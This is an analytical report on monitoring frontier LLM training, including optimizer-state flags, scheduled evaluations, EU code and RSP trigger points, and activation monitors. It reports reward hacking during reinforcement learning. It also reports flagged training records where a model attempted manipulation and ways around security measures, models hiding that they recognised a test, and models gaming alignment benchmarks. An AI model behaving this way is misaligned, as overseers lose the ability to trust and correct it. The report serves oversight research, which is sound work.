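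Similar swings appeared in several other tests and persisted when Wen and colleagues measured probabilities instead of accuracy. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout. The model could presumably do the arithmetic all along, but it switched between doing so and following the pattern. Its behaviour changed suddenly, but it probably did not gain a new ability.

Whether abilities appear suddenly could still matter for safety. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others became slightly less misaligned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that if abilities can appear after little extra training, tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. A test at 2.19 trillion tokens would have been misleading about the model only 20 billion tokens later.

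Wen and colleagues also loaded Adam's saved state at a checkpoint and trained for one more step. The model's answers hardly changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01. The swings therefore seem to build up over many steps, which leaves time for a warning. The experiment doesn't show whether m or v changes before a swing, but researchers could use the saved states to check. They could compare each layer's m and v at checkpoints just before a swing with those from stable periods, then test any rule they found on the later part of the run.

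### Broader skills and new stages of training

Broader skills mostly improve gradually. *How2Everything* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2 checkpoints write step-by-step instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.09 to 10.43 over eight pretraining checkpoints, with no gain above about 2.5 points between consecutive checkpoints. It then more than doubled to 22.29 after mid-training. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), GSM8K scores also rose sharply just after mid-training began, then declined. Developers choose when a new stage starts, so they don't need a monitor to predict when such a jump might happen.

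One language model with 1.9 billion parameters did improve suddenly without a new stage. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), its C-Eval and MMLU scores stayed around 27 and 26 for the first trillion tokens, then reached about 36 and 33 by 1.2 trillion. The data mixture had not changed, and the learning rate had not yet begun to fall. The developers could not explain the rise. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice and the scores started near chance, so the model may have learned the answer format, as some of Zhao and colleagues' models did. Its loss may also have crossed a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found.

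Checkpoints are often too far apart to show how quickly a change happened. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 models on prompts in which no label appeared twice. The 1-billion-parameter model answered 60% of them with a label after 315 billion training tokens, but only 13% after 839 billion. These two results don't show whether the drop took a hundred steps or 250,000.

Intermediate checkpoints can also understate what a model has learned. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints from a long run did worse than models trained to completion on the same number of tokens. An ability that seems to arrive late may therefore depend partly on the drop in learning rate at the end of training.

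No public training run seems to have checkpoints close enough together to show whether complex abilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, appear suddenly.

### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Some attempts score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. This behavior, called reward hacking, can spread within a few dozen training steps.

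In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit such a flaw. More of them did after the experimenters fine-tuned them on another model's outputs. The cheating rates of these models started near zero, but the models learned to cheat within 100 steps, and in two of them the rate peaked at 80% to 90%.

The frequency of cheating is an obvious warning signal. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts involve cheating, and notes that the initial frequency helps to predict it. Suppose the odds of cheating grow by 10% per step. Onset is then about 72 steps away if one attempt in 1,000 involves cheating at the start, and about 48 steps away if one in 100 does. With 768 attempts per step, the default in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), even cheating at a rate of one in 1,000 would appear in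 about half of the steps. An optimizer signal would have to warn earlier than a count of cheating attempts, or detect kinds of cheating that the count misses.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two models on coding problems with five seeds each. Both models tried to cheat and failed for about the first 10 steps, solved problems honestly until about step 25, and then cheated successfully. Counting instances of cheating at step 20 might have misled an observer into concluding that the problem had gone away.

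Counting successes doesn't help when a model never succeeds at first. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports training models on programming problems that they initially failed on every attempt. Ordinary training stalled. The experimenters then added a warm-up that gave partial credit for each test a program passed. When they returned to rewarding only complete solutions, the model suddenly found the key strategy. The paper calls this grokking, although the model hadn't first memorized the answers.

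*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of such jumps. Until a model can reliably solve a long problem, most of its few rewards come from lucky guesses, so the gradients contain little useful information. If so, Adam's averages would also be mostly noise until shortly before the jump. The share of tests passed would probably be a better signal, because it can rise before any program passes every test.

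## Using such signals to monitor frontier training

Signals in optimizer state could more realistically help decide when to test a partly trained frontier model than when to stop its training. No such signal is reliable enough to justify stopping a run. If signals are used to time tests, a false alarm would lead only to an extra test, and regular tests would still catch most of what the signals missed. Whether this works better than testing more often depends mainly on how much each test costs.

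### When developers test models now

The European Union expects developers of the most capable models to test them during development, but lets them choose when. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that each company must describe and justify. A company can define these points by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. Depending on the results, it may have to test more thoroughly or carry out a full risk assessment. In any case, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and if the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

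The code is optional. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act for these models since August 2026.

The code's list of trigger points is open-ended, so a company could add a flag based on optimizer statistics. It would have to justify the flag, which would be hard on current evidence but easier if the flag only added tests to a fixed schedule.

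Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds in terms of what a model could do. One is the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier version committed the company to reducing risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current one separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also introduces public Risk Reports, in which the company explains whether it thinks the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes these reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

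Developers mostly publish test results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, summarizes evaluations run before their release. Some testing starts on earlier versions. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before publishing them.

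*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the next system card and finds modest improvements in the biological tests. Mowshowitz expects some future model to show a sudden gain, and doubts that testing each new model will give advance warning of it.

Monitoring for instability is routine and separate from monitoring for new abilities. K2-V2 and K2-Horizon used automatic rules to find loss spikes, and engineers can soon see from the loss curve whether a run has recovered. Checking for a new ability takes longer because someone has to test the model. Both kinds of monitoring can use the same logs, but they need separate alarms, or the many loss spikes would hide the few flags that might indicate a new ability.

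### From a flag to a decision

A monitor for new abilities could work like this:

1. Every ten steps, the training code records a few statistics for each block of weights, such as the average of v, the average of m²/v and the gradient norm. With 1,000 blocks and four statistics, that makes 4,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. A run of 500,000 steps would produce about 800 megabytes.
2. A program predicts each statistic from the loss, the learning rate and the batch size. It raises a flag when the measured values stay far enough from the predictions for long enough. The developers set the threshold so that a normal run raises about as many flags as they can afford to investigate.
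3. After a flag, the system saves a checkpoint that includes the optimizer state and the position in the training data. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the weights and both moments take up 12 terabytes as 32-bit numbers.
4. Training continues while evaluators test the checkpoint on other machines. They compare it with the last one they tested, starting with quick automated tests and moving on to more demanding ones if something has changed.
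5. The developers decide whether to carry on, test more often, pause or return to an earlier checkpoint. They follow rules that they wrote before the run began.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may not follow instructions yet, and a high learning rate can hide part of what it has learned. Evaluators may therefore need to fine-tune a copy briefly before they test it, which adds to the cost.

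In this design, the signal doesn't have to come before the change. A flag raised half a day after a new ability appears is still useful if the next scheduled test is a week away. Flags that come too early are more of a problem, because the first test finds nothing. In Xu's experiments, the flag came 200 to 112,000 steps before grokking. One solution is to repeat the test 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps after the flag, doubling the delay each time. Eight tests would cover 128,000 steps, though the last gap would be 64,000 steps.

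Step 5 matters only if the company is willing to act on the result. Developers have shown they can accept delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the decision. Pausing for a day or two to finish a worrying test would be a much shorter delay, but stopping mid-run leaves expensive hardware idle.

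### Flags compared with fixed intervals

Suppose a training run takes 100 days and costs $200 million, a set of automated tests costs $20,000, and one important change happens at an unknown time. Running the tests every five days means running them 20 times, which costs $400,000, or 0.2% of the cost of the run. On average, the tests find the change 2.5 days after it happens.

The developers could instead test every ten days and save the other ten tests for flags. The next table assumes that if a flag catches the change, the test finds it half a day after it happens, and that all other flags come at random times.

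| How the developers use 20 tests | Average delay in finding the change |
|---|---|
| Every 5 days | 2.5 days |
| Every 10 days, plus 10 flags that never catch the change except by luck | 3.7 days |
| Every 10 days, plus 10 flags with a 50% chance of catching it | 2.1 days |
| Every 10 days, plus 10 flags with an 80% chance of catching it | 1.1 days |

The flags shorten the average delay only if they have more than about a 37% chance of catching the change. No published result shows that any signal could do this in a large model with only ten flags. The longest possible delay also doubles, from five days to ten.

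Testing more often is a strong alternative. Without any flags, the developers would need about 44 evenly spaced tests to match the average delay of 1.1 days. The 24 additional tests would cost $480,000 at $20,000 each, and even daily testing would cost only 1% of the price of the run.

The comparison changes if each test costs $1 million, since the 24 extra tests would add $24 million. Some of the most informative tests are hard to repeat because they depend on people. The system card that Mowshowitz reviewed describes two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths, with 16 participants each. No company could repeat such exercises every few days. Flags would therefore be most useful for deciding when to run tests like these, while automated tests run on a fixed schedule.

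### Objections to the design

After a flag, the evaluators still have to find out which ability is forming and whether anyone should worry about it. To search broadly, they could run both checkpoints on 1 million varied passages of 1,000 tokens each, then read the passages where the loss changed most. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, running the checkpoints on these passages would add less than 0.01% to the compute. As with any probe set, an ability that affected none of the passages would go unnoticed.

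The tests may also be weak in ways that better timing would not help. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to game them.

Results from small models may not carry over to frontier models, which can be 100,000 times larger than the largest network with a measured lead time for grokking or circuit formation. Developers could check by logging the monitor's flags without acting on them, continuing to test at fixed intervals, and counting afterwards how many changes the flags would have caught. This adds very little work because the regular tests happen anyway. But a single run might contain only a few important changes, and the developers would probably change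 their architecture or optimizer before the next run.

Changes to the learning rate, batch size or data can also trigger flags. Developers know when they will make these changes, so they could test the model after each one, whether or not there is a flag. This would be safer than ignoring flags for a while after each change, because abilities are most likely to jump at those times, such as at the start of mid-training.

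A monitor may miss an ability that develops slowly. Suppose a statistic grows by 1% a day and the monitor flags a 10% rise over the previous day's value. The statistic would double in 70 days without triggering a flag. If the monitor instead compared it with its value at the last tested checkpoint, it would flag the change after ten days. This also limits how far a model can drift between tests. But most statistics drift in any long run, so the rule could trigger tests at fairly regular intervals whether or not the model's abilities have changed. Regular tests are still needed for changes that don't affect the statistics.

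### Access for outsiders

Outside evaluators would usually have to rely on the developer's account of these statistics. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic. An API returns the model's outputs, so evaluators cannot use it to inspect the optimizer. METR later published a broader assessment of how AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. Evaluators' access therefore depends on their agreement with the company.

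That may be changing. Amodei proposes that legislation provide for embedded evaluators, and in an earlier essay he called for them to have the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Such an evaluator could, in principle, check the training logs and confirm that the company tested the model after each flag.

The public would probably see less. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact sensitive details about its training methods from Risk Reports. Statistics for each layer could reveal the learning rate schedule and something about the architecture, so companies may be reluctant to release them.

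The EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, has the right to see each signatory's safety framework without redactions. If a company used optimizer flags as trigger points, the framework would have to describe them. This would matter because a company could set the threshold so high that no flag was ever raised. But the description would not show whether the company followed its rule. The company could give an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would reveal any later changes but would not prove that the log was originally accurate.

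Logs of optimizer state could be useful even if they never provided a warning. The code of practice notes that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, it may already have lost or overwritten information about what led up to it. This risk is especially high for optimizer state, which changes at every step. A log of its main statistics could help investigators narrow down when a model changed and which layers changed most.

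### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Some developers already use internal monitors that read activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Activations show something about what the model is doing now, while optimizer state shows how recent training has been changing its weights.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards such monitors to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both training and deployment. Models' outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better at thinking without writing than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Optimizer statistics don't depend on written reasoning,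 but they can't show what the model was thinking about.

Anthropic has also used activations to choose which training records to examine. *White-Box Interpretability* describes an automated system that searched records of a Mythos model's reinforcement learning and flagged those where an internal feature's activity was at the 99th percentile. The flagged records contained attempts at manipulation and ways around security measures. In one case, a feature linked to guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

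This resembles the design for optimizer flags, except that each flag identifies a specific behaviour and gives a clue about what is wrong with it. This method also produces false alarms, since a rule that flags the top 1% of records for each feature would flag 10,000 of every million even if nothing was wrong.

Activation monitors can also target a specific kind of misconduct, such as reward hacking. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and it trained classifiers that detect it in real time. Optimizer state seems to add little for this problem.

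The average of v may be more useful in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produces behaviour that people and monitors can examine, but during pretraining the model only predicts existing text, so a new ability can go unnoticed until someone tests for it. Activation monitors also require someone to find the relevant features or train a classifier, and a classifier built for one checkpoint may not work on a much later one because pretraining keeps changing the network. The average of v means the same thing throughout the run, as long as the optimizer and its settings stay the same.

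Developers could combine the two methods by saving a checkpoint when the optimizer state raises a flag, then examining it with activation tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one candidate tool. It trains two copies of the model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Evaluators would want to know this after a flag, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful explanations, so a plausible description can still be wrong.

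Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques. Even so, activation monitors are clearly further along than optimizer signals. They have already uncovered misbehaviour in frontier models, while the evidence for optimizer signals in large models is still about loss spikes.

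### A retrospective test on open training runs

Researchers can take the next step without a frontier developer's cooperation. Wen and colleagues have already loaded Adam's saved state from a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B. The swings in that model's arithmetic answers would be good events to test the signal on because they happened in a large model, late in a real pretraining run.

The saved optimizer states alone would probably not be enough. The checkpoints on either side of a swing were about 20 billion tokens apart, which would be 2,500 steps with batches of 8 million tokens. At β₂ = 0.95, v mostly reflects only about the last 20 steps, so each saved state would describe less than 1% of the interval before it.

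Researchers could fill the gaps by loading a saved state, training on the same data in the same order and logging the statistics at every step. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, replaying 20 billion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations. If each processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the replay would take about 2,700 processor-hours and cost roughly $5,300 at $2 per processor-hour.

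The researchers would first date the swings from behaviour, without looking at the optimizer state. They would then replay 20 intervals that end in a swing and 20 that don't, at similar learning rates, for about $210,000 in total. They would use half of each group to choose an alarm rule and the other half to test it. They would also have to check that each replay ended with the same behaviour as the original run, because small numerical differences between machines could make a swing disappear.

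The test has ten intervals that end in a swing and ten that don't, so only a strong signal would stand out. If the rule flags ten intervals and eight of them end in a swing, the chance that random flags would do at least as well is about 1%. If seven do, the chance is about 9%. The rule would also have to do better than the loss and the gradient norm, which the same replays would provide.

The swings probably involve no new ability, so success would not show that the signal can predict one. A better test, for both optimizer statistics and the gradient noise scale, would be to predict which random seeds lead to induction heads first. By the same estimate, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, which was enough for OLMo-2 to learn to copy, would take about 90 processor hours, so 50 seeds would cost less than $10,000.
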